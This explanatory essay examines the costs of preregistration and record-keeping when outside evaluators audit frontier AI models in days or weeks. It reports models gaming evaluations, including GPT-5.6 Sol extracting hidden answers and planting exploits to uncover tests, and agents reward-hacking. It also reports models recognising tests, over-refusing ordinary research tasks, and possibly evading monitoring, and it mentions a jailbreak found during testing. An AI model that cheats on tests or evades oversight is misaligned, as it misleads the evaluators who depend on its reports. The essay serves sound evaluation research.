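# The costs of rigorous documentation when frontier AI models are tested in days or weeks

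## What is recorded when a frontier model is audited before release?

In a pre-deployment audit, auditors examine a frontier AI model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards before its public release. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose systems of their day; *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes those up to one year behind the state of the art. Auditors look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at attacking computer systems or helping to make biological weapons. They also look for misaligned behaviour, which departs from what developers and users intend, such as deceiving a user or quietly doing a task badly. They often have only days or a few weeks to do this. Methodologists now also ask them to follow practices used in clinical trials and psychology: fixing plans in advance, keeping complete records, and publishing enough detail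 for someone else to check the result.

A developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI trains the model, tests it with its own staff and decides when to release it. Government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and independent evaluators such as METR, a non-profit research group, also test some models before release, but they depend on the developer for access. In September 2026, eWeek reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI, which had tested the model's predecessor, Mythos 5.

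Brundage and colleagues use the word "audit" more strictly. They define evaluation as any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation behind it, and verification as confirming that a particular claim is true. In their usage, a frontier AI audit does both, covers the whole company, and involves deep access to non-public information. Testing one model for a few weeks is narrower, but an outsider who wants to check that testing needs much the same records.

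### From first access to published finding

The work starts before the model arrives, and the first record is a dated plan. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes staff writing, reviewing and approving their experiments, and draft reports of results, before they start setting up the model. They call this preregistration, which means recording the questions, methods and analysis rules before anyone sees the results.

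The testing window runs from the evaluator's first access to the date its findings are due. The evaluator receives a checkpoint, a saved version of the model. The developer may keep training the model afterwards, so the tested version can differ from the released one. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) dealt with several versions in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, which tested whether a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 would sabotage safety research. They had designed some scenarios around the behaviour of an earlier checkpoint, and for one comparison they used Opus 4.5 because the snapshot was unavailable. They disclosed both facts and explained why they expected similar results, details that a log listing the model only as "Opus 4.5" would have omitted.

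The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has nine countries and the European Union as members. In its *Best Practice* document, the network recommends storing test results with the model version, the provider serving the model, the exact version of the test code, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's answers are.

Evaluators then adjust prompts, tools and settings to bring out what the model can do, a step called elicitation. A model may fail a task under one wording and pass it under another, so evaluators try many. They record the settings they tried, which ones they dropped and why. The International Network also wants evaluators to tune on one set of questions and report scores on a separate set, since tuning on the reported questions can inflate the score.

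Every test run leaves a transcript, the full record of inputs, outputs and tool use. Often a second AI model grades the transcripts, and evaluators should keep its logs too, because graders make mistakes that a summary figure hides. In the Opus 4.5 tests, the grading model flagged a small share of runs as sabotage. Staff read a sample of the flagged runs and judged every run in the sample a false alarm. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how test conditions change safety scores, reports a bug in the scoring code that produced a false gap of 48 percentage points on one measure. The researchers found the bug only by reading raw responses next to the scores.

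In some runs, the software crashes, or the model refuses the task or answers in a form the grader cannot read. The evaluator can drop these runs, repeat them or count them as failures. This choice can change the result, so the record should list any excluded runs and the rule for excluding them. It should also list tests the evaluator did not run. Souly and colleagues, for example, skipped one group of scenarios in the setting where the model works without a user, and they marked the gaps on their charts.

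A deviation log is a dated list of departures from the preregistered plan, with reasons. The log in *Safety Under Scaffolding* includes a switch to a different statistical estimator for the main analysis. The researchers also disclose that a second phase reused test items from the first, although they had planned to use fresh ones.

Together these files form an audit trail, a set of linked records that lets another person trace a reported finding back to the runs and decisions behind it. Dates are an important part of the trail. The preregistration document for *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), a study of how well AI models check code and scientific results, presented one analysis as planned in advance. A reader would have had no reason to doubt this without the project's dated files, which showed that the result already existed a day before the registration. The researchers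 withdrew the document and disclosed the error.

The evaluator next writes draft findings and usually shows them to the developer. Brundage and colleagues think companies should have set opportunities to correct factual errors and add context, and that evaluators should keep the companies' comments on file so that any pressure on the conclusions is visible. Sometimes the developer has more say. METR stated at the start of its report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal team had required review and approval of the text, because METR had received sensitive information. A useful record of this stage would include the draft, the company's comments and the resulting changes.

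According to Brundage and colleagues, a full final report covers scope and exclusions, the level of assurance, conclusions, reasoning, recommendations and, where confidentiality permits, the evidence. The public may see far less. At release, developers publish a system card, which reports the model's tests and safeguards and may cover outside work in a single line. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 has one sentence on external testing of the model's ability to do AI research, reporting that the findings were consistent with the company's own. That sentence may be accurate, but a reader of the summary cannot tell how many tests were run or whether any produced contrary results.

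### How a true sentence can mislead

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a model lies about its work. The model repairs some software and then reports whether the repair passed its checks. The evaluator writes four versions of the instructions, runs each 50 times, and considers three rules for what counts as a lie. These numbers are invented.

| Runs out of 50 that count as a lie | Any false statement | False statement left uncorrected | False statement that looks deliberate |
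|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 9 | 5 | 2 |
| Prompt B | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Prompt C | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Prompt D | 11 | 7 | 3 |

The published report reads, "In 50 runs the model never deliberately misreported its results." That is true of prompt C under the strictest rule. An evaluator who wanted to raise the alarm could write, just as truthfully, that the model made false statements in 22% of runs. In both cases, the reader cannot see the other eleven cells. The reader also cannot distinguish the report's evaluator from a colleague who chose prompt C and the strictest rule beforehand and ran nothing else, although the colleague's result deserves more trust.

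This is selective reporting, and it can happen without dishonesty because favorable batches often arise by chance. If a model lies in 5% of runs whatever the prompt, a batch of 50 runs will contain no lies about 8% of the time. The chance that at least one batch contains no lies is about 27% with four batches and about 62% with twelve. An evaluator who sincerely believes that batch used the "best" prompt, and reports only that one, will make the model look safer than it is.

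Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, measured how much such choices can change a result. The study tested for anchoring, the tendency of a number seen first to pull later estimates towards it, across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and data-handling rule. The measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have reported human-like anchoring, none at all, or the reverse. Researchers have similar freedom in experiments on people, but recruiting and paying participants slows the search for a preferred result. Another run with an AI model takes seconds and costs pennies, and the discarded prompts don't appear in the paper.

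Asking a sceptical reader to repeat the test does not solve this. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, point out that the prompt may well give the same answer again on the same model, because the researcher chose it for giving that answer. They tried 11 configurations on 20 models, using two tasks in which they knew the true effect was nil. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, it failed to do so on the next model released in 73.9% of cases on one task and 72.7% on the other. This is encouraging for auditors who commit to a plan before they receive a new model, because they cannot have tuned the plan to that model's quirks. But the protection is partial, since roughly a quarter of the false effects carried over.

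Both studies concern research that uses AI models as subjects or instruments. In a pre-release audit, by contrast, an evaluator looking for the upper limit of a dangerous capability is supposed to search for the prompt that works best, because an attacker would. Picking the highest score is then part of the method, and the evaluator has to record how hard they searched and whether the final score came from fresh questions. This method doesn't suit tests of propensity, which is how a model tends to behave rather than what it can do. The worst result from forty prompts shows that somebody can provoke the behaviour, but it is weak evidence of how often the behaviour will occur in ordinary use.

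### Scripted tests and open-ended audits

Capability tests are largely scripted. The evaluator has a fixed set of questions or tasks, a rule for marking them and often scores from earlier models for comparison. The evaluator can put most of this in a plan months ahead, even if the prompts can't be finalized until the model is available.

Alignment audits, which look for misaligned behaviour, are harder to plan because the auditor does not know what form the behaviour will take. UK AISI describes a similar contrast in its expert testing. Staff either take a model through defined steps of a scenario or start from a broad goal, such as making a lot of money, and see how far the model gets. Much alignment auditing is now automated. *ANCHOR* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, describes how Petri, a widely used tool, works. An auditor model invents a scenario, then plays the user and fakes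 the responses of software tools over many turns. Developers use this approach before release, and *ANCHOR* cites the testing of Claude Opus 4 as an example.

Souly and colleagues built their sabotage tests on Petri, and their account shows why a plan for this kind of work will have to change along the way. Their auditor model could roll a conversation back and try again, typically when the tested model refused or remarked that it might be in a test. One scenario could therefore have several branches, and the tested model might voice suspicion in the first but not in the last. The team openly defined three ways to count suspicion: in the last branch only, in any branch, and as an average over branches. The last-branch count was generally lower because the auditor tended to abandon branches where suspicion was strong. These definitions are a real audit's equivalent of the scoring rules in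 the invented example.

The team also changed the scenarios during testing. The tested models refused even some supposedly ordinary research tasks, which the team traced partly to the auditor's instruction to find misalignment. That instruction had led the auditor to turn harmless tasks into objectionable ones. The team removed it, ran a gentler version and published the wording they had cut. No plan could have specified that fix in advance, but a dated note written at the time could record it in a few lines.

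The auditor has even more need to improvise when a model can recognise a test. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) start their auditor from part of a real coding session to make the setting more believable. A reader then needs to know which session the auditor started from as well as what the auditor did next. The International Network's guidance does not cover propensity tests, so its detailed advice on records applies mainly to scripted tests, which are easier to document.

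### What the records cost

The most obvious cost is the staff time spent writing plans, labelling files, reading transcripts and answering queries. Release delay is how long the work postpones the model's launch. The confidentiality burden is the effort of protecting the developer's secrets, the evaluator's unpublished tests and any hazardous information, plus the loss when a finding has to stay private. Brundage and colleagues expect costs to rise with the level of assurance, because the auditor takes less on trust.

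Whether an hour of this work is expensive depends partly on how often someone has to repeat it. A fixed cost pays for something reusable, such as a plan template or logging software. UK AISI built Inspect, a free testing framework, and an evaluator who adopts it gets much of the logging without writing new code. A per-release cost returns with every model. If a template takes 40 hours to write and serves eight audits, it costs five hours per audit. Reading 300 transcripts at five minutes each takes 25 hours every time. (Both figures are illustrative.)

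How much documentation delays a release also depends on when the work has to happen. A delay moves the release only if it falls on the critical path, the chain of tasks that sets the earliest possible finishing date. OpenAI describes a "blocking" alignment evaluation that models like GPT-6 Astra must go through before its own staff may use them, so a slow day there holds up whatever comes next. Other work can be done later. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 is dated June 9, and its changelog lists corrections from June 11, including some to figures that carried the wrong model's name. Those corrections took time but held up nothing. A preregistered plan can't be put off in this way, because its value lies in being written before the results.

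When an outside evaluator has a fixed deadline, keeping records may leave less time for testing rather than delay the release. Two people working five eight-hour days have 80 hours in total. If each spends an hour a day on records, they have ten fewer hours for testing.

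## How much time do outside evaluators get?

Most outside evaluators whose testing windows are public had between three working days and three weeks. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, lists the windows that developers and evaluators have disclosed. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research. miclchen only spot-checked it and advises readers to go to the original documents.

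Four of the testing windows below also appear in the evaluator's or developer's own account: METR's for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, UK AISI's for Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, and the non-profit SecureBio's for its biological risk tests of GPT-5.5. The other four come from passages that miclchen quotes from such accounts, so they are a little less reliable.

| Model and release | Evaluator | Window | What the figure covers |
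|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days or three weeks | Length of the work, in two accounts |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | Evaluation; first access came four weeks before release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days at most | Time from first access to release |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | Evaluation, with changing checkpoints |
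| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Testing of an early snapshot |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Testing of an early snapshot |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Access to two pre-release checkpoints |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that actual windows are often much shorter. Only the window for GPT-5 comes close, since METR received its first checkpoint 20 business days before the release, though its evaluation took three weeks.

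### Has testing time shrunk?

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it put into safety testing. According to Investing.com's summary, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and reported that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" for their evaluations. A second summary, The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, compares six months of testing for GPT-4 with days for o3, which OpenAI was about to release. People involved described the newer tests as less thorough. A former technical employee objected to testing checkpoints while OpenAI was still developing the model.

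Johannes Heidecke, who leads OpenAI's safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that automated tests had saved it time and that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

Evaluators can use automation to run a fixed set of questions on a model overnight, and a longer testing window would add little there. Automation helps less when they have to invent a test or work out why a result looks odd. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities, because they usually lack the time to design new methods, build software around the model or repeat failed tests.

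The six-month figure for GPT-4 is also uncertain. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, about seven months before launch, but miclchen found no statement of how long they had access. Some windows were already short before April 2025, as METR had six days with o1-preview in September 2024. METR's later windows at OpenAI were mostly longer, with three weeks for GPT-5 and two for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, while UK AISI's time with Anthropic's models decreased. The large drop therefore seems to have come between GPT-4 and o1-preview, and the documented windows since then show no steady trend.

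Company staff work to the same release dates as outside evaluators. Anthropic disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Opus 4.6 extensively to debug the software that was testing it and to analyse the results. A misaligned model could in principle use this work to distort its own evaluation. Anthropic thought the risk was small in this case, but warned that teams on compressed schedules may accept code changes they don't fully understand. An auditor would want a log of those changes, but a hurried team may not write one.

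### Why the figures are hard to compare

OpenAI's system card for o3 put METR's work at 15 days, while METR's report put it at "only three weeks". Both can be true, since 15 working days make three working weeks. If OpenAI meant calendar days, METR may have included preparation or analysis time that OpenAI left out. The two sentences, as miclchen quotes them, don't make clear which kind of days OpenAI meant. The difference is large for anyone planning the work, since 15 calendar days contain only 10 or 11 working days.

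The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models. Anthropic says UK AISI's testing of Opus 4.5 began on Thursday, November 13, 2025, and lasted 8 days. If those were calendar days, six of them were working days, and UK AISI's time fell by half for Opus 4.6, to three working days. Comparing the published figures of 8 and 3 directly would give a drop of five-eighths. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had "less than a week" in one place and one week in another.

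Evaluators can also have access to a model for longer than they can usefully test it. METR's published log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max shows how late useful testing can start. METR received an early checkpoint on November 4, 2025, and another on November 7. On November 11, OpenAI told METR to treat the second one as final. A day later, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and said METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. Except where METR's report refers to an early checkpoint, its results date from after this warning. METR sent OpenAI a preliminary version of the report on November 14 and published it on November 19. METR therefore had between two days and a week of the two-week window to produce those results.

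The first eight days still had some value. METR asked OpenAI questions about how it had trained the model, and had answers to the most critical ones by November 10. It also read failed runs from an earlier checkpoint to find broken tasks. But an evaluator who had planned two weeks of testing and record-keeping would have had to repeat much of both.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) dates SecureBio's assessment from April 2 to April 9, and SecureBio confirms that it had access on those dates. During that time, three of its scientists spent about 22 hours in total questioning the models by hand, or roughly one working day each. The rest of the evidence came from automated tests. Hours of expert time measure effort better than days of access do, but evaluators seldom publish them.

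Team size varies as well, so tests that last equally long can involve very different amounts of work. Microsoft's red team, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, put more than 70 experts on GPT-5 over several weeks, according to a passage that miclchen quotes. The team was not independent, because Microsoft is a major investor in OpenAI.

The version of the model that evaluators get can matter more than how much time they have. OpenAI turned off its content filters for SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, but the model itself still refused many of the protein-design tasks, and SecureBio could conclude little from the few answers it got. For GPT-5.6 Sol, released to a limited group in June 2026, OpenAI also supplied a version without learned refusals. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes how that version set a new high score on a task about evading the checks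 that DNA suppliers run on orders. The ordinary version refused the task outright.

Time spent testing an early checkpoint may be less informative than time spent testing the final model. Anthropic compared the two for Opus 4.5 and found that the released version refused harmless requests somewhat less often and remarked somewhat more often that it might be in a test. Anthropic saw no significant change in sabotage-related behaviour, so UK AISI's main finding probably still held. For Opus 4.6, UK AISI later confirmed that its conclusions appeared to fit the final model. SecureBio planned to repeat its tests on the released GPT-5.5, which differed slightly from the checkpoints it had used.

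Safeguards can change late as well. UK AISI took six hours of expert work to develop a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied for GPT-5.5. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify the final set-up because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

A longer window doesn't necessarily solve this. To get 20 business days before release, an evaluator may have to start on an earlier version of the model, and Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the model may change too much in the meantime. The evaluator then needs time at the end to repeat the most important tests on the final version.

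The length of many outside evaluations is undisclosed. The GPT-5.5 system card gives dates for SecureBio's testing but none for its other outside evaluators: UK AISI, its American counterpart CAISI, the security company Irregular and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage. In its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) describes its access in some detail, including the final checkpoint and the model's raw reasoning, but gives no dates or duration. SecureBio's summary of its own tests on that model also omits how long they took.

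These gaps could bias the table in either direction, because an evaluator with very little time has a reason to mention it as a limitation, and a developer that allowed a lot of time has a reason to advertise it. The newest window in the table is from April 2026, so the table doesn't show how long evaluators had with later models such as Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

The missing dates make METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol harder to interpret. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. But the model cheated so often that the estimate depended on how METR treated the cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours when counting cheating as failure, more than 270 when counting it as success, and 71 when discarding those runs, with a range from 13 to 11,400. METR did not consider any of these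 figures robust. A reader who knew that METR had only a few days might conclude that it needed longer to repair its tasks or collect more runs, whereas the same result after a month of testing would point to a problem with the tasks themselves.

More time would not have settled another of METR's concerns, that future models might learn to evade OpenAI's monitoring. METR thought a traditional pre-release evaluation could not rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

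### Why Apollo gave no assessment of Opus 4.6

Apollo Research received an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday, January 24, 2026, and another on Monday, January 26. Anthropic released the model on Thursday, February 5, which left at most eight working days before release day. According to miclchen, Apollo has indicated that it had less time than these dates suggest.

In preliminary testing, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model frequently remarked that it might be in a test. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so Apollo could conclude little from its good behaviour. Apollo decided it could not learn much more without substantial further experiments, which it expected would take significant time to develop, so it gave no formal assessment. Apollo and Anthropic wrote in the system card that the testing should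 not count as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

The release date may have cut the audit short, but the statement doesn't say that it did. It mentions no request for more time and no refusal by Anthropic, and it doesn't estimate how long the experiments would have taken. It does give the dates, what Apollo saw and why Apollo stopped, which is more than most system cards offer about outside tests that produced a result. Without the statement, a reader might have taken "no egregious misalignment" as a finding that the model was well aligned.

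UK AISI did reach findings on Opus 4.6 in three working days. It saw no sabotage of safety research in its scenarios. The model refused to help with such research in 26% of interactions, compared with 60% for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 mentioned being in a test in only 2.3% of interactions, although Apollo had reported high levels of such remarks. Apollo published no rate, and the two groups may have used different snapshots, but the discrepancy is most likely due to differences in their scenarios. For its audit of Opus 4.5, UK AISI had already built software that produced coding sessions the models struggled to distinguish from real ones.

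Even so, UK AISI had not solved the problem that stopped Apollo. When it showed Opus 4.6 two conversations and asked which was the test, the model chose correctly 80% of the time. Apparently, the model could often recognise a test without saying so. UK AISI, which had three days, warned that this complicated its results and that it had tried only a limited number of sabotage scenarios.

Evaluators can sometimes assess a model even when it suspects it is being tested. In April 2026, Apollo reported results for GPT-5.5, although the model showed clear signs of suspecting an alignment test in 22.1% of samples. Apollo had versions of two earlier models to compare it with, and noted which results the model's suspicion made hard to interpret.

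The difference between UK AISI and Apollo on Opus 4.6 probably came more from preparation than from the number of days. UK AISI had recently examined Opus 4.5 for the same kind of sabotage and could build on that work. Apollo needed new experiments and learned this only after seeing how the model behaved.

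## What does it cost to write the test plan down in advance?

UK AISI had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, but it could build on tests it had made for an earlier model. It tries to start every testing window roughly as prepared as that. The institute says it designs each evaluation in full beforehand, so that staff can run it as soon as they have access.

The preregistered plan has four parts. The background covers earlier research and the risk model, which is an account of how a capability could lead to real harm. The methodology covers the tasks, the scoring, the analysis and the baselines, which are the scores of people or other models used for comparison. The elicitation protocol covers how staff will look for the prompts, tools and jailbreaks that bring out what the model can do. The fourth part sets out the expected form of the results, including the headline statements.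 Staff might draft "The model completed __ of 40 tasks, compared with 22 for the best earlier model" and fill in the blank later.

Staff leave the final prompts, set-up and hyperparameters (settings such as temperature) out of the plan because they can't choose them well until they have access to the model. A plan for a hacking test might therefore commit staff to trying up to ten prompts on practice tasks and running the best one on new tasks, but it couldn't include the wording of that prompt.

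Vaccaro's template for experiments with AI agents is stricter. Researchers who use it record the exact model version, the settings and the verbatim prompts before they collect data, and they disclose how many prompts they tried while preparing. Researchers can do this with a public model, but outside evaluators can't try their prompts on an unreleased checkpoint until they get access to it.

The purpose also differs. Vaccaro defines preregistration as a public commitment, whereas UK AISI's listed aims are internal. The institute wants the team to agree on what the report will look like, to have less work and uncertainty during testing, and to give research directors and outside advisers time to comment. None of this requires publishing the plan. But outside readers can rely on the plan only if the evaluators can later prove what it contained and when they wrote it. The evaluators can still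 keep the contents private until release.

In its 2026 guidance, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science uses almost the same definition as UK AISI and calls preregistration best practice. It suggests, as a starting point, tuning on 70–80% of the questions and keeping the rest for the reported score.

Holding questions back makes scores less precise. If a model gets about half of 100 questions right, its score has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Scoring it on only 25 of them raises the standard error to 10. The loss matters little when an evaluator has thousands of short questions, but it matters when there are only a few dozen long tasks. The network leaves open which practices evaluators should put first when they can't follow them all.

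### Does planning save time during testing?

It probably does, but mostly by moving the work. Suppose a plan takes 40 hours to write and review, and two people have three eight-hour days with the model. If they write the plan during the window, they have 8 of their 48 hours left for testing. If they write it a month earlier, they have nearly all 48, but they still had to find the 40 hours somewhere. (UK AISI gives no hours for its own plans, so these figures are illustrative.)

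The total falls only if the evaluator can reuse the plan. If the next model needs different tests, the evaluator spends most of the 40 hours again.

METR's experience suggests that capability tests can go out of date quickly. In its February progress report, METR (2026) said that the tasks behind its original time-horizon estimates had mostly taken human contractors eight hours or less. METR had since expanded the set, but the new version was already nearly saturated, meaning the strongest models passed too much of it to be measured well. METR still used that version in its June report on GPT-5.6 Sol. By November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), also published by METR, reported that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

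Replacing such tasks takes a lot of work because the measurement depends on knowing how long each one takes a human expert. Timing three experts on a single 40-hour task would take 120 hours of skilled work, three times as much as the whole plan in the example above. When the tasks change, an evaluator can keep the definition of cheating, the rule for crashed runs and the layout of the report. Baselines last longer than the tasks but still need updating, which UK AISI does by periodically running its automated and agent tests on public models.

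However good the plan is, some work has to happen during the testing window, because elicitation and checking results both require access to the model. When UK AISI described its system of testing tiers, it expected the lightest, fully automated tests to take a few days, or one to two weeks including quality assurance and reporting. Those were targets for an institute that already drafted its reports in advance. It later had three working days with Opus 4.6, well short of the one to two weeks.

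The tiers also add planning work. If the automated tests give a concerning or surprising result, UK AISI moves on to more intensive ones, such as probing by outside experts, which can take weeks. Staff have to plan these intensive tests in advance, even though they may not need to run them.

Vaccaro accepts this kind of branching plan, as long as researchers write the decision rules beforehand. In one of the template's examples, researchers switch to harder questions from a backup set if a pilot run shows accuracy above 90%. A "surprising" result is a much looser trigger than accuracy above 90%. UK AISI has said it eventually wants to define in advance which results would cross a capability threshold. Until an evaluator does that, staff can decide after seeing a result whether it was surprising enough to need more work, and the release date gives them a reason to decide it wasn't.

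### One set of runs, three answers

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is a good case for judging what a rule chosen in advance can do. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR calculates a model's time horizon, the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, from its results on over a hundred software tasks.

The difficulty was cheating, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to uncover the tests it would face. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

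The invented numbers below show how the treatment of such runs changes the answer. Each row covers 20 runs.

| Task length | Honest successes | Honest failures | Cheating runs | Success rate, cheating counted as failure | Success rate, cheating counted as success | Success rate, cheating runs dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 14 | 3 | 3 | 70% | 85% | 82% |
| 16 hours | 6 | 5 | 9 | 30% | 75% | 55% |
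| 64 hours | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0% | 100% | No data |

If cheating counts as failure, the success rate drops below half at a task length between 4 and 16 hours. If cheating counts as success, the model passes every 64-hour task, and the evaluator has no tasks longer than that to try. If the evaluator drops the cheating runs, the success rate is just above half at 16 hours, and the remaining runs don't show where it falls below half.

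METR's real estimates follow this pattern. The 11.3-hour estimate, which counts cheating as failure, had a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. The estimate of more than 270 hours was far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. The 71-hour estimate was so uncertain because dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

METR's standard method, which it had before it saw this model, is to count cheating as failure, so applying the rule took almost no extra work. An evaluator without such a rule could have published 11 hours or 270 and defended either. Because METR named its usual method, readers know that 11.3 hours is the figure to compare with earlier models and that the other two figures show how much the result depends on how cheating is counted.

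The 11.3-hour figure may be too low, because the rule gives a model no credit for a task it cheated on but could have solved honestly. Counting the cheat as a success can overstate the model's ability, since finding a hole in a test is a different skill from writing the software. Evaluators can agree on a convention in advance and still disagree about which figure better describes the danger.

Someone also has to decide which runs were cheating, mainly by reading transcripts, and any cheat they miss counts as a success. The number of cheats may depend on choices the plan leaves open. METR believes cheating rates can vary with the evaluator's prompts and the exact wording of the task.

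Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found a large effect of this kind in coding agents. Vaid gave them problems with a faulty test that they could pass only by breaking the rules. Of 68 agents working alone, 30 cheated when their instructions included a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Only 4 of 68 cheated in a team setting where that sentence was missing and nobody had yet submitted any work. Vaid attributes the difference to the sentence. So an evaluator who fixes the counting rule in advance, but not the instructions, can still change the result a great deal.

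METR had no honest runs on some tasks, and no counting rule could have changed that. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the state of the art, but it based this on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

A fuller plan could have prepared for that outcome. For example, METR could decide that if more than a quarter of runs on the longest tasks involve cheating, it will publish all three figures, call the estimate inconclusive and turn to other evidence it named beforehand. This is close to what METR did anyway. The need for such a rule is obvious after testing one model, and adding it to the plan for the next would take a few lines.

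An evaluator who hasn't written down an analysis rule by the time the results arrive can still use analysis blinding. *A survey on how preregistration affects the research workflow* (Sarafoglou, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) mentions it as an alternative to preregistration. Researchers collect their data as usual but choose the analysis using an altered copy that hides the effect, for example by shuffling the outcomes. In an audit, one person could shuffle the scores before a colleague decides how to treat crashes, refusals and cheating. This would probably take an hour or two, but it has to happen within the testing window.

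### What preregistration costs in other fields

Sarafoglou and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence on how researchers experience preregistration. They surveyed 299 researchers, mostly psychologists, who had published both preregistered and ordinary studies. Respondents rated its effects from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral and higher was better. On average, they thought preregistration made projects longer (3.07) and work-related stress slightly worse (3.73). They saw the most improvement in their analysis plans (6.01), and preparatory work such as pilot studies also improved (5.37). Overall, 88% would recommend preregistration to others in their field.

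They had all stuck with preregistration long enough to publish, and people who gave up on it may think otherwise. Sarafoglou and colleagues also heard from 56 researchers who had never preregistered. Fewer than half would recommend it, and only 7% would consider it for their own future work. That group is a poor sample, since under 3% of the people invited replied.

A rating of 3.07 can't be converted into days, which is the larger problem for anyone budgeting time for an audit. Psychologists also set most of their own deadlines, so they can tolerate a longer project. An evaluator with a fixed release date can't extend the project, so the extra time has to come from the weeks before the model arrives or from the testing itself.

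The survey itself shows how little work it can take to depart from a plan. Sarafoglou and colleagues had preregistered that they would keep collecting answers until the group without experience was at least 90% as large as the other. After nearly 2,000 invitations they ran out of time and resources, stopped at 56 and disclosed the change in a couple of sentences.

Other studies of researchers' opinions are broadly consistent with this. PreReg (2023), which provides preregistration templates, reported on a survey of psychologists by Lisa Spitzer and Stefanie Mueller. The main obstacles to preregistration were the time it takes and uncertainty about what to include, though a template helps with the uncertainty.

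Some of the scientists interviewed for *Qualitative study reveals perceived barriers and facilitators of preregistration in animal research* thought that preregistration helped them manage their time, draft papers and publish sooner. UK AISI hopes for the same benefit from drafting reports early. None of this shows that the benefit is larger than the cost. *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations* examined how well such plans restrict researchers' later choices, but did not have the data to answer that question.

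The best source for estimates of the hours involved is medicine. The law requires many clinical trials to register on ClinicalTrials.gov, which the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs. NIH's *Submission for OMB Review; 30-Day Comment Request; Information Program on Clinical Trials* (2026) estimates that a first registration takes 8 hours and that each of eight later updates takes 2. Submitting the first results takes another 40 hours, and each of two updates to them takes 10. The total is 84 hours, including 24 for registration and its updates.

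These are official averages, not timings of people at work. According to the registry's *Burden Statement*, the hours include reading the instructions, gathering the information, and completing and checking the form. They don't include designing the trial. Eight hours is therefore the average time for describing a finished design to a registry, whereas most of the work in UK AISI's preregistration is the design itself.

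An evaluator who already has the tasks, code and scoring rules could probably describe them in a test plan in less than a day, since much of the detail is already in files. Eight hours of writing would take up a tenth of a two-person team's time in a five-day testing window, but none of it if they wrote the plan before the window opened.

The registry's procedure for updates suits AI testing less well. A trial's staff can spread 16 hours of updates over the life of the trial. METR's checkpoints for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max changed within days, and an evaluator in that position has to record changes while testing. At two hours each, recording four changes would take a full working day. A dated line in a deviation log takes a few minutes and contains most of what a later reader needs, so evaluators have little reason to copy the registry's procedure.

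### Can anyone plan an open-ended audit?

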